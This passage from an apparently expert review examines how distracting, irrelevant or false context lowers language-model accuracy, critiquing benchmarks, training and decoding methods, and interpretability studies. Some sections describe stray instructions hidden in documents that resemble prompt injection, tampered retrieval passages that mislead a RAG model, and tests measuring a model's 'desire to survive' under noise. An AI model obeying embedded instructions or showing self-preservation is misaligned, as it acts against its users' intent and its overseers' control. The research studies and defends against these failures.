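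The passages were 100 to 150 tokens long, so 10% of a 128,000-token input is about 100 hard distractors, far more than most search-based systems supply. The number of hard distractors may matter more than their share. Llama scored 82.5% on 4,000-token inputs in which every distractor was hard, which contained about 30 of them. It scored 78.0% on the longest inputs when 3% of the text was hard distractors, which is also about 30. Each score comes from 200 questions, so the difference could easily be chance.

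#### Why the first distractors do the most harm

The paper's explanation of the curve also points to number. A model gives each earlier token a raw attention score, raises e to the power of that score, and divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose that all passages are equally long, and ignore the question and instructions. Let there be n_e easy distractors whose scores fall short of the answer passage's by a margin d_e, and n_h hard ones that fall short by d_h. The answer passage then receives this share of the attention:

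1 / (1 + n_e × e^(−d_e) + n_h × e^(−d_h))

Gao and colleagues measured the margins in the small set of Llama's components that fetch information from the input, and found margins of about 7 to 10 for easy distractors and 2 to 3 for hard ones. For example, with margins of 8 and 2.5 and a total of 1,000 distractors, the answer passage would get 75% of the attention if all the distractors were easy, 11% if 100 were hard, and 1% if all were hard. The first 100 hard distractors therefore cause most of the loss.

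The formula explains the shape of the accuracy curve better than the size of the drop. Llama's accuracy fell by less than a third while its calculated attention to the answer fell about sixtyfold, so a tiny share of attention must often be enough to answer correctly. The researchers also tried sharpening the trained model's attention, which should have favored the answer passage. Accuracy got worse at every proportion of hard distractors, perhaps because the model had never trained with sharpened attention.

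#### Length and content together

The same experiment also allows a comparison across lengths.

| Model | Easy filler, 4,000 tokens | Easy filler, 128,000 tokens | Hard distractors, 4,000 tokens | Hard distractors, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 87.0% | 82.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.5% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 93.0% | 91.5% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

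Llama's score fell by 2 points when the input was lengthened with easy filler, by 6.5 points when a short input contained hard distractors, and by 27 points when a long input contained hard distractors. The combined drop is much larger than the 8.5 points expected from adding the two separate effects, partly because a longer input has room for more hard distractors.

Llama lost only 2 points, which is surprising because Du's group had seen the same model lose far more to blank space. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Most of the Google queries need one fact from one passage, while Du's problems required further work after the model had found the evidence. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, Llama lost 16.5 points with the same easy filler.

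Gao's group also tested filtering. One run started with inputs of about 131,000 tokens in which 80% of the distractors were hard, and removed hard passages step by step. The other started with 20% hard and removed random Wikipedia passages instead. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both runs until the inputs were down to about 47,000 tokens, although the second run kept all its hard passages. The first run pulled ahead only at the last step, when it had almost no hard passages left.

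The researchers conclude that partial filtering helps mainly by shortening the input. The evidence for this is good, but random Wikipedia passages are real text that also competes for the model's attention, so removing them changes content as well as length. Removing only the sentences about green grass would have been a cleaner test.

#### Single sentences and the order of the text

In Chroma's experiments, much smaller amounts of misleading text did harm. In one, the model had to say what writing advice someone got from a college classmate, and the correct answer was to write every week. The distractors included a college professor's advice and the classmate's worst advice. One such sentence lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm generally grew with the length of the surrounding text. Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models more often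 gave a confident wrong one.

Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which left its length and wording unchanged. All 18 models did better with shuffled text, although the researchers had expected the hidden sentence to be harder to spot there, since a stray remark stands out in a coherent essay. This result is hard to explain by position, length or content. Mixing sentences had greatly hurt performance in the math experiment by Gupta, Liu and Zou, but the mixing there could also break up the problem the model had to solve, whereas Chroma's answer stayed in one sentence.

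### Chat histories and agents

Long inputs in everyday use are often old conversations. Chroma tested models on 306 questions about a user's chat history. The full histories averaged about 113,000 tokens, and the parts needed for the answers averaged about 300. Every model did better when given only the needed parts, including models that reasoned before answering. One question was how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomatoes. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that it did not include the dates.

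This is a realistic comparison, but cutting 113,000 tokens to 300 changes position, length and content at once. Someone also had to know which 300 tokens mattered. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that selecting text beats supplying all of it. Its code is public, which makes the claim easier to check.

#### NoisyBench

The benchmark NoisyBench, which *Lost in the Noise* introduced, covers a wider range of work. It uses eleven existing datasets:

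- three that require answers from retrieved documents;
- three that test reasoning, including competition math and graduate-level science;
- three multiple-choice sets on social bias, self-awareness and a model's desire to survive;
- two in which a model uses tools to serve a shop's or an airline's customers.

Each of 2,766 questions appears in a clean version and three noisy ones: one with random documents, one with random chat histories, and one with hard distractors that resemble the question. For most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the hard distractors and checked that they neither changed nor revealed the answer. The retrieval tasks already included hard distractors.

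| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the small model in the last row and depends heavily on the method of averaging. The scores are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down. Most of the drop comes from one result, the model's success rate on the shop task, which fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of the model's eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or about 45%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ordinary average falls from 80.2 to 57.0, or 29%. These are still large losses for models that were strong in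 2025.

The losses varied greatly between tasks. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition math but from 74.8% to 25.2% on the shop task. A math problem contains everything needed to solve it, whereas a shop assistant has to look up orders and rules, and misleading text can lead it to the wrong ones.

The paper also claims that random text alone can make models misaligned. Its main evidence is a test of social bias, but random documents lowered scores on that test only from 94.0% to 90.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0% to 87.0% for DeepSeek-R1. The larger drops the paper cites, to 60.5% and 33.7%, came from hard distractors, which imitate the theme of the question, according to its table of results. The questions about survival support the claim better, since random chats lowered Gemini's score on them from 84.4% to 53.7%. Still, a wrong multiple-choice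 answer after 20 unrelated conversations may reflect ordinary confusion rather than a change in what the model would do.

Noise and length also vary together. The benchmark paired each question with 100 documents or 20 chat histories, so even the "random" results reflect both unrelated content and a much longer input.

#### Agent workflows and longer reasoning

The same researchers put their models into an agent workflow with tools such as a search function and a calculator. This improved results on clean inputs but worsened them under all three kinds of noise. The researchers suggest that agents rely on whatever their tools return, carry early mistakes into later steps, and run more searches based on misleading text, which adds still more noise. These explanations are plausible, but the comparison tested only the complete workflow and doesn't measure how much each behavior contributed.

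Distractors also made models reason for longer. Models wrote more, and answered less accurately, when a distractor resembled the question more closely, but longer distractors did not produce longer reasoning. Resemblance therefore seems to prompt the extra reasoning, probably because the model keeps checking whether the text is useful. This fits the suspicion that confusion causes long reasoning at least as much as the reverse.

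#### A reward for finding the useful text

Neither instructions on how to use the context nor systems that rewrite and condense it did much to protect models from the noise, and those systems sometimes removed information the task needed. Training models to imitate good answers usually made the models worse.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards, worked better. The researchers tested a reward for correct answers, both alone and combined with a second reward called RARE. To earn RARE, the model must copy or paraphrase the helpful part of the input in a marked section of its reasoning, which a second model checks against a reference. With hard distractors, Qwen3-4B scored 24.6 before training, 31.5 with the first reward and 33.4 with both. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 41.6, 42.3 and 44.4, respectively.

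The paper reports a much bigger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 35.7 to 55.5, but the eleven scores behind the second figure average 44.6 by the paper's method, so the improvement is moderate.

RARE has an advantage over penalizing attention to distractors, because a model can't earn the reward by ignoring everything that looks added. But it needs a reference marking the useful text in every training example, so someone has to decide what is relevant before training begins.

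### Notes that read like instructions

Documents often contain instructions, such as "revise this paragraph" in a draft. If a user asks for a translation of the draft, the model should translate that instruction, not follow it. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test built around such cases. They resemble prompt injection without an attacker, since the instructions are ordinary leftovers from editing, email and software.

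Each test item has one real instruction and a text containing three stray instructions, drawn from a pool of more than 40. The user may send the real instruction with the text, send it after the text, or put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. To pass, an output must carry out the real task, follow none of the stray instructions and keep the right format.

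Larger models often did worse. In the Qwen3 family without explicit reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). Su and colleagues suggest that larger models infer a structure in the text, treating some of it as the real content and the rest as instructions. Small models might also pass because they are less likely to follow any instruction, but they had to complete the main task as well, so this can't be the whole explanation.

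Explicit reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3 models that use all their weights for every token and have up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the scores of three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The paper presents this partly as a benefit of scale, but the smallest of those three models has 30 billion parameters in total, so architecture or training may matter more than size.

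Reinforcement learning with the test's criteria as the reward improved robustness by up to 15.5% without harming the models' general ability to follow instructions. This is encouraging because a model could easily learn to resist stray instructions by becoming less likely to follow any instructions.

As in the math experiments, the reference answer depends on what the user meant. Someone who pastes in notes ending with "Output as JSON" may have meant that line as an instruction to the model. The test marks where the reference text begins and ends, which makes the intended reading fairly clear, but people often paste text without such marks.

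GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro did better than most models on DistractionIF, though neither was fully robust. Both date from late 2025 and are among the newest models in these long-input experiments. The leading models of December 2026 are considerably stronger, but the results on model size suggest that greater capability may not remove every kind of distraction.

### Clinical questions and patient messages

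Doctors have to decide which of a patient's remarks about family, work and other illnesses matter. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Medical large language models are easily distracted* with MedDistractQA, which adds simulated everyday distractions to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Neither retrieval nor further training on medical text eliminated the models' distraction, and in some cases they made performance worse. This is not very surprising for retrieval, since the passages it adds may also be distracting.

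The effect of an added remark depends on the kind of remark and on the model. *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT’s medical counsel?* found that casual conversation significantly impaired ChatGPT-3.5 on exam questions but had no effect on ChatGPT-4. However, *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a later model, became less accurate when the prompt stated an outside opinion forcefully.

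A colleague's opinion is often good evidence in medicine, so a model that always ignored it would lose useful information. The study recommends that users phrase opinions tentatively and supply the complete patient history, examination findings and test results. *EXCISE* (2026) instead removes distracting sentences from medical questions. Both approaches can be sound, but removing sentences is safe only if the system can tell a distracting sentence from one describing a symptom that doesn't yet fit the diagnosis.

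*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) varies features of clinical cases that are supposed to have no clinical meaning, namely the patient's gender, the writing style and the format. It tests whether these changes affect models' treatment choices in the same way as clinicians' choices. Comparing models with clinicians, instead of with a fixed reference answer, is useful where doctors reasonably disagree. But agreement with clinicians is an awkward standard here because a model could match them by sharing their bias, and the paper itself cites evidence linking gender to unequal treatment.

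It would also be wrong to aim for treatment recommendations that never change when a case is altered. The researchers note that some alterations may hide or play down clinical information, which could make a different treatment choice reasonable. Gender can be relevant to the diagnosis. Lower abdominal pain in a young woman may indicate an ectopic pregnancy, which a doctor would not consider in a man, so changing one word in the case can change the correct next step.

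## Experiments that test ignoring and using context together

A model can do well on a test made up only of irrelevant insertions by ignoring all the accompanying text. Other tests supply a false passage, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and count an answer as correct only if it agrees with the passage. A model can score 100% on these by repeating whatever it reads, which is an equally bad habit because anyone who can edit its documents can control its answers.

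If a test includes both items where the context helps and items where it doesn't, a model can't do well by always using the context or always ignoring it. Researchers have built such tests in several ways, but they disagree about whether a model should answer from memory or decline to answer when the context doesn't help.

### Reading systems that missed changes in the question

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, looked for answers that stay the same when they should change. They changed the question but not the passage. Their main test used BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know*. SQuAD 2.0 adds to the original SQuAD over 50,000 questions that look answerable but have no answer in the paragraph. A system must recognise these and abstain. One strong system had an F1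 score of 86 on the original SQuAD and 66 on SQuAD 2.0.

In one example, the passage describes how the Spanish attacked Fort Caroline and renamed it San Mateo. Asked for Fort Caroline's new name, BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. The researchers' program then replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer". BERT still answered "San Mateo", now with 99% probability.

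The program searched for such failures by swapping names in the question for other names of the same type. It counted a success only if BERT gave its old answer with a higher probability than before. With the largest search, it succeeded on 54.7% of the questions BERT had tried to answer. Some altered questions still had the same answer or made no sense, so the researchers checked 100 successes by hand and judged 84 valid. BERT therefore made a real mistake on roughly 46% of the questions. Swapping ordinary words instead of names succeeded up to 95% of the time, but only about half of those successes were valid.

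Welbl's group then tried two remedies, both of which trained BERT to abstain on extra questions with swapped names. One swapped the names at random, and the other used swaps that had already fooled the model.

| Training | Successful attacks | F1, answerable questions | F1, unanswerable questions | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.7% | 77.1 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| Random swaps added | 18.9% | 72.2 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
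| Successful attacks added | 28.3% | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.7 |

Random swaps gave the best protection without changing the overall score. The model lost 4.9 points on answerable questions and gained 4.7 on unanswerable ones, as it would if it had simply become more likely to abstain. But a second result suggests that training it to notice changed names in questions also taught it to read more carefully. Jia and Liang had added misleading sentences about the wrong name to passages where every question has an answer, and on these the model's F1 score rose from 66.0 to 70.3.

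Newer models can also miss changes that matter. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models of the time on 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. With 90% of the problem text deleted, the models' programs still passed the original tests 85% of the time, probably because the models recognised well-known problems from a fragment. When a change to a single quantifier (a word such as "all" or "some") altered the task, only 54% of the programs failed the original tests, which the study treated as a sign that the model had responded to the change. That figure may overstate how often the models adapted, because the researchers ran only the original tests, which a broken program can also fail.

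### Training a model to follow relevant text and ignore the rest

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, measured both abilities in Google's T5 and PaLM models. They called following relevant text "controllability" and resisting irrelevant text "robustness". By their definition, a text is relevant if it logically entails an answer to the question, even a false one. Let M be the original model and M′ the model after further training. They wanted M′ to meet two conditions:

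- If c entails an answer a to q, then M′(c, q) = a.
- If c entails no answer to q, then M′(c, q) = M(q), the answer that the original model gives with no text.

The second condition is a form of insertion invariance. It requires the model to keep its original answer even if that answer was wrong.

To measure controllability, the researchers chose questions that all five of their models could answer from memory. They replaced the correct answer in a supporting passage with a plausible false one. In one altered passage, for instance, officials met in Russia instead of Hungary to dissolve the Warsaw Pact. A model passed if its output contained more than 80% of the words in the false answer, not counting common words such as "the".

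The robustness test used unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0. A model passed if fewer than half of the words in its answer appeared in the passage, whether or not the answer was right. For example, one question asks how British art has survived in Normandy, while the passage is about Norman art in Britain. The trained model answered "In museums", which passed because the passage doesn't mention museums. A model that gave this answer to every question would do very well on robustness but fail the controllability test.

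#### The training mix

The training method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), used four kinds of example. About two thirds of the data came from SQuAD 2.0, where the researchers' sampling weights work out as follows:

| Text supplied | Share of SQuAD examples | Answer the model learned to give |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the correct answer | 43% | The correct answer |
| Supports a false answer | 5% | The false answer |
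| Supports no answer | 31% | The original model's own answer |
| None | 21% | The original model's own answer |

After KAFT training, the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion parameters, was 24 times as controllable and 6 times as robust as the same model trained in the usual way, which teaches the correct answer whether or not the text supports it. Controllability cannot exceed 100%, so the usually trained model's score was about 4% at most. The KAFT model was 1.6 times as robust as PaLM before any of this training. The researchers also tested whether KAFT made models worse at using helpful context. With ordinary passages that supported the correct answer, the KAFT models did about as well as the others.

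Another comparison shows why the usual training makes models ignore their context. The training sets below contained no false passages and differed mainly in how many examples required an answer the text did not support.

| Training data | Controllability, PaLM 62B | Controllability, T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer taught with every text | 15% | 37% |
| Text counts as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
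| Stricter check that the text supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
| Same check, and the noisiest dataset removed | 52% | 69% |

A training example that pairs a useless passage with a correct answer rewards the model for ignoring the passage and answering from memory. With enough such examples, the model learns to ignore useful passages too.

KAFT trains a model to follow relevant context even when that context is false. Given a passage that wrongly links Roger Waters and David Gilmour to the Rolling Stones, the trained model named that band instead of Pink Floyd. Neither metric tests whether the model can recognise an unreliable passage. Li and colleagues suggested that future models could rank several sources by how trustworthy they are.

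### A model told to answer only from the text

KAFT teaches a model to fall back on its own knowledge when the text is irrelevant. Many RAG systems instead tell the model to answer from the passages or not at all. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B with this instruction. The main experiment was about tampered passages, but its control runs are more relevant to distraction. Each row of the table covers 147 runs on 37 distinct questions.

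| Text supplied | Instruction | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three retrieved passages | Use only the passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | Use only the passages | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| None | Use your own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% |

With three off-topic passages, the model's accuracy fell by 84 points to 0% because it followed its instructions. The prompt told it to reply "Not enough information" if the passages were insufficient, and it correctly did so in all 147 runs. Fasolino checked the answers against the true facts, so these refusals were counted as wrong. Fasolino also describes the model as following its instruction absolutely, so the drop is not evidence of distraction, although it looks like the most severe case in any of these experiments.

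The comparison with the last row changes both the text and the instruction, and two further runs would separate their effects. In the first, the model would get the strict instruction and no passages. It would presumably abstain, which would show that the off-topic passages had changed nothing. In the second, it would get the off-topic passages and permission to use its own knowledge, so any loss of accuracy would be real distraction. Without the second run, the experiment can't show whether this model is easy to distract.

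The strict rule still has a drawback for users who want the fact. The model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when given no text, but abstained when given retrieved passages that didn't contain the answer. Eight questions followed this pattern, which helps explain why the model did better with no passages than with retrieved ones.

In the main experiment, a program altered facts in the passages, for example by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid. Of the questions the model had answered correctly with clean passages, it got 35.7% wrong when one passage was altered and 72.0% wrong when all three were. Fasolino calls this the "fooled rate", but many of these failures were refusals. With three altered passages, the model abstained 62.9% of the time and repeated an altered detail in only 15.2% of its answers. A model instructed to use only the passages follows that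 instruction when it answers "Madrid", but the score counts the answer as a failure. The score therefore measures how useful the whole system is to someone who wants the truth, not how well the model follows its instruction.

### Methods that aim to improve both sides

#### FaithfulRAG

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, found that pushing a model to trust its context can replace one kind of error with another. They used passages in which someone had replaced the correct answer with a false one, and counted the false one as the reference answer. A model can fail by sticking to the answer it gives from memory, or by taking the wrong item from the passage. These are the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B on altered SQuAD passages:

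| Method | Kept its answer from memory | Took a wrong answer from the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| CAD | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| COIECD | 7.2% | 20.2% |
| FaithfulRAG | 9.0% | 3.1% |

CAD and COIECD are earlier methods that adjust next-word probabilities to give the context more influence. Both made the model less likely to ignore useful context but more likely to follow context it should have ignored. The paper's total error rates for COIECD differ between its error analysis and its main results, so the exact sizes of these changes are doubtful, but CAD shows the same shift.

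FaithfulRAG works in three stages:

1. The model writes a short background passage from memory and extracts a list of facts from it.
2. The system cuts the supplied text into small chunks and picks the five most similar to those facts.
3. The model drafts an answer from these chunks and judges whether they are enough. If they aren't, it adds material from the full text and answers again.

With this method, Llama's accuracy on the altered SQuAD passages rose from 69.5% to 86.3%. Zhang and colleagues also measured the loss of useful context by running every method on the original passages. FaithfulRAG's accuracy rose slightly, from 95.2% to 96.6%. CAD's accuracy fell by 4.1 points, and the accuracy of another method, which prompts the model to play a role, fell by 13.8 points.

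The evidence that FaithfulRAG helps a model ignore useless text is weaker. It comes from RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, half of which can't be answered from the text. The paper gives one score for both halves, so a gain could come from either. Llama-3.1-8B's score on this set rose from 67.3% to 81.4%, but two of the three models in a supplementary test got slightly worse.

#### Intent-Guided Decoding

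In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) use the user's instruction to set which source the model should follow. In strict mode, the user tells the model to follow the text. In truth mode, the user warns that the text may be wrong and asks for the true answer. Both modes use the same passages and questions.

Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, computes three sets of probabilities for each next word v. One comes from the ordinary prompt (p_user), one from a prompt that orders the model to follow the text (p_ctx), and one from prompts without the text (p_mem). It combines them as

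p_final(v) ∝ p_user(v) × (p_ctx(v) / p_mem(v))^λ

A positive λ favours the text, a negative λ favours memory, and λ = 0 leaves the ordinary probabilities unchanged. Suppose p_user gives "Madrid" 60% and "Paris" 40%, p_ctx gives them 90% and 10%, and p_mem gives them 10% and 90%. "Paris" then rises to 86% with λ = −0.5, and "Madrid" rises to 93% with λ = 0.5. The system chooses λ from the user's instruction, how much the text and memory disagree, and how confident and reliable each one seems. Before any of this, a separate filter substitutes the model's answer from memory if that answer is stable and much more likely than the text's.

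The researchers used three question sets with supporting passages and three with false ones. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Mode | Passages | Correct response | Ordinary RAG | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Supporting | Follow the text | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| Strict | False | Follow the text | 82.5% | 90.1% |
| Truth | Supporting | Give the true answer | 86.2% | 81.4% |
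| Truth | False | Give the true answer | 30.0% | 73.9% |

The ordinary model mostly failed to reject false passages, even after a warning. The new method more than doubled its accuracy on them. Jin and colleagues also measured the loss of useful context, which averaged 4.8 points for this model in truth mode. Across all five models and three sets, the loss ranged from 0.6 to 7.2 points. They acknowledge that stronger correction prevents more errors caused by false passages but also discards more correct evidence.

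Their headline score gives supporting and false passages equal weight, but false passages may be much less common in practice. Truth mode raises Qwen2.5-14B's score by 43.9 points on false passages and lowers it by 4.8 on supporting ones, so it helps overall only if at least one question in ten comes with a false passage. Augenstein's group found that retrieved text rarely conflicts with a model's memory, so many systems may fall below that threshold.

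None of the six sets tests passages that are merely irrelevant, although those with supporting passages include some distractors. *Parameters vs. Context* (2026) covers a wider range, testing a training method called TRACE on correct, wrong, self-contradictory, irrelevant and partly relevant text. The correct passages are needed to check whether a model still uses good evidence after learning to resist bad evidence.

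### Rewriting the input before answering

A simpler idea is to remove the distracting text before the model answers. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had a model first rewrite the input, keeping only the useful part, and then answer from the rewritten version alone.

In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, and Mary has three times as many and adds 10 more. The problem also includes the irrelevant fact that Max has 1000 more books than Mary. Llama-2-70B, an early open model, included the books in its equations and answered 328. When it first rewrote the problem without the sentence about Max, it gave the correct answer, 25. On GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors, rewriting raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

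The method did better on general-knowledge questions to which the user had added a tentative opinion, such as a suggested answer. Rewriting the input raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% the model scored without the opinions. When the model saw both the original and the rewritten input, accuracy fell to 74.5%, so the unwanted text still had an effect even when a clean version was available.

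Weston and Sukhbaatar only partly measured the loss of useful context. Some of the users' opinions were correct and had helped the ordinary model, but rewriting removed that benefit. That loss is worth accepting if users' guesses are mostly wrong, but not if the user is an experienced doctor. They also noticed that weaker models sometimes left out text when copying, such as the end of a long poem, but did not measure this clearly.

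The GSM-IC score includes any harm from deleting sentences needed for the solution, but doesn't measure that harm separately. Running the rewriter on problems without distractors would have isolated it. Adding sentences that change the answer would have been a harder test. A rewriter that deletes the sentence about Liz's peaches improves the input, but if it also deletes the one about her gift of 4 apples, the model will answer 12 instead of 16. GSM-IC has no items that would reveal this error. Yoran's entailment filter had the same weakness, and the damage was visible only because the researchers also tested the filter on good search results.

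### Scoring the two versions together

Separate averages for ignoring and using context can come from different questions, as they did in Li's experiment. A stricter method builds two versions of each question and gives credit only if the model handles both. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs a context that contains the key information with a minimally edited version that no longer supports an answer. The model must answer with the first and abstain with the second. Because the edit is small, length and topic are of little use in telling the two apart. A model trained with KAFT would fail on the second version whenever it answered from memory, because the two tests have different correct responses to insufficient text.

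*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives another reason to compare answers question by question: average accuracy can hide changes in both directions, as it did for BERT.

*PersEvalBench* (2026) tests how well models judge whether a reply makes proper use of what is known about a user, and it pairs each faulty reply with a matching good one. On 50 scenarios, withholding the relevant history made five judges reject many more good replies, an effect that their average on faulty replies alone would hide. They caught an average of 60.8% of the faulty replies when the researchers withheld the relevant history, and 62.8% when the researchers withheld only unrelated text. But they rejected 67.6% of the good replies without the history, compared with 14.4% with it. They judged both replies correctly in 19.6% of pairs without the history and 60.8% with it.

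The same thing can happen in a test of distraction. The scores below are invented. Each model answers 100 arithmetic questions in two versions, one with an added sentence that leaves the answer unchanged and one with an added sentence that changes it.

| Model | Correct with the irrelevant sentence | Correct with the relevant sentence | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 84 | 78 |
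| C | 20 | 84 | 12 |

Model B ties with A on the irrelevant sentences and with C on the relevant ones, although A ignores nearly every added sentence and C uses nearly every one. B scores far higher than both in the last column, which counts the questions a model got right in both versions. That count can't be calculated from the other two columns, since a model that scored 50 on each version could get both right on 50 questions or on none.

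## Measurements inside the model

Test scores can show that an irrelevant sentence changed a model's answer, but not where in the computation the change arose. Several groups have tried to locate it by recording the model's internal values with and without the added text, then altering some of those values to see whether the original answer returns. If a few components only caused distraction, a designer could switch them off without affecting the model's use of helpful text.

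Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each token has an internal vector, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in much of this work, has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, or 1,024 in total.

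### Tokens that have already appeared

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a fact before a question about something else. For example, they stated that bananas are white inside, then asked what color mangoes are inside. The statement about bananas made "white" a more likely answer. A random word such as "Promotion", placed alone before the question, also became more likely as the next word. In all five models they tested, a token became more probable once it had appeared in the input, whether or not it had anything to do with the question. They call this effect contextual entrainment.

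The probability of such a token typically rose by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the token often remained very unlikely. In a test on capital cities, mentioning another country's capital raised that wrong answer's average rank among Llama-3.1-8B's possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th, but the correct answer stayed first. Entrainment is therefore much more common than distraction, which requires a loss of accuracy.

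Some of the added sentences even helped. Llama's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". Adding a sentence before the prompt stating that Russia's primary language is Russian shifted the top continuations to "Spanish".

To find the heads responsible, Niu's group gave every head an on/off switch and trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct and distracting logits while turning off as few heads as possible. For capital cities, this turned off 36 heads. The gap was 10.8 without the distracting sentence, 7.7 with it, and 13.2 with it and those heads off. The gap exceeded its original size because the switches were trained to widen it, not to restore it. Turning off the heads lowered accuracy on spelling correction and translation by at most 3 points.

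Other kinds of fact produced different sets of 30 to 110 heads, which suggested that each kind has its own entrainment heads. Zheng and Shi (2026) dispute this in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They selected 80 heads using a mixture of 19 relations. Searches on single relations shared an average of 33 heads with this set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Across all 19 searches, 75 of the 80 heads appeared at least once, but this is weaker evidence because about 63 would be expected to appear by chance. Zheng and Shi conclude that the searches find a shared component for following context, along with parts that depend on the relation.

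#### Less entrainment, but little recovery

In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) also found shared heads. They measured entrainment as how much a sentence's presence in the prompt raised the log-probability, per token, of the model repeating the whole sentence. The table shows averages over the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models.

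| Heads switched off | Entrainment | Change in accuracy, question alone | Change in accuracy, with an added true statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 0 (77.5%) | 0 (60.7%) |
| Random heads | 2.01 | −4.1 points | −1.8 points |
| Heads chosen for each relation | 0.05 | −6.8 points | +1.4 points |
| Shared heads (2–4% of all heads) | 1.11 | −2.3 points | +3.8 points |

The added statement lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Switching off the shared heads halved entrainment but recovered less than a quarter of that loss. Removing nearly all entrainment recovered even less, although it also damaged the model's ordinary answers, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Repetition of earlier tokens therefore probably explains only part of distraction in these models.

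Entrainment can weaken or strengthen as models get larger. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement boosted its wrong answer by 9.69 logits in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest, but the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Liu and Chu, however, found that larger models were slightly more likely to repeat false statements. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different measures and model families, but they don't provide a simple rule for predicting how a much larger model will behave.

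### The Intrusion Pathway

A promoted word can lower the probability of the right answer by competing with it, but that doesn't explain why the right answer's own logit falls. Kukreja and colleagues tried to explain the drop in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They divided context into five classes and measured how an example of each changed the logit of "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is".

| Class | Added text | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
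|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (gives a false answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same kind of fact, other subject) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
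| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

The golden sentence is also an answer-preserving insertion, since the reference answer is Berlin with or without it. The working definition of irrelevance therefore groups it with the sentence about computers. To separate the two, the researchers had to consider whether a text is evidence for the answer, which they could do because they already knew the answer.

The researchers studied five open base models (models without instruction tuning) with at most about 8 billion parameters. The prompts included factual questions and unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The irrelevant text was either a sentence of about 12 tokens or a Wikipedia paragraph of about 100. By default, the researchers used the sentence that hurt performance most on each question, so the reported losses are larger than an average sentence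 would cause. Choosing sentences at random gave the same general pattern.

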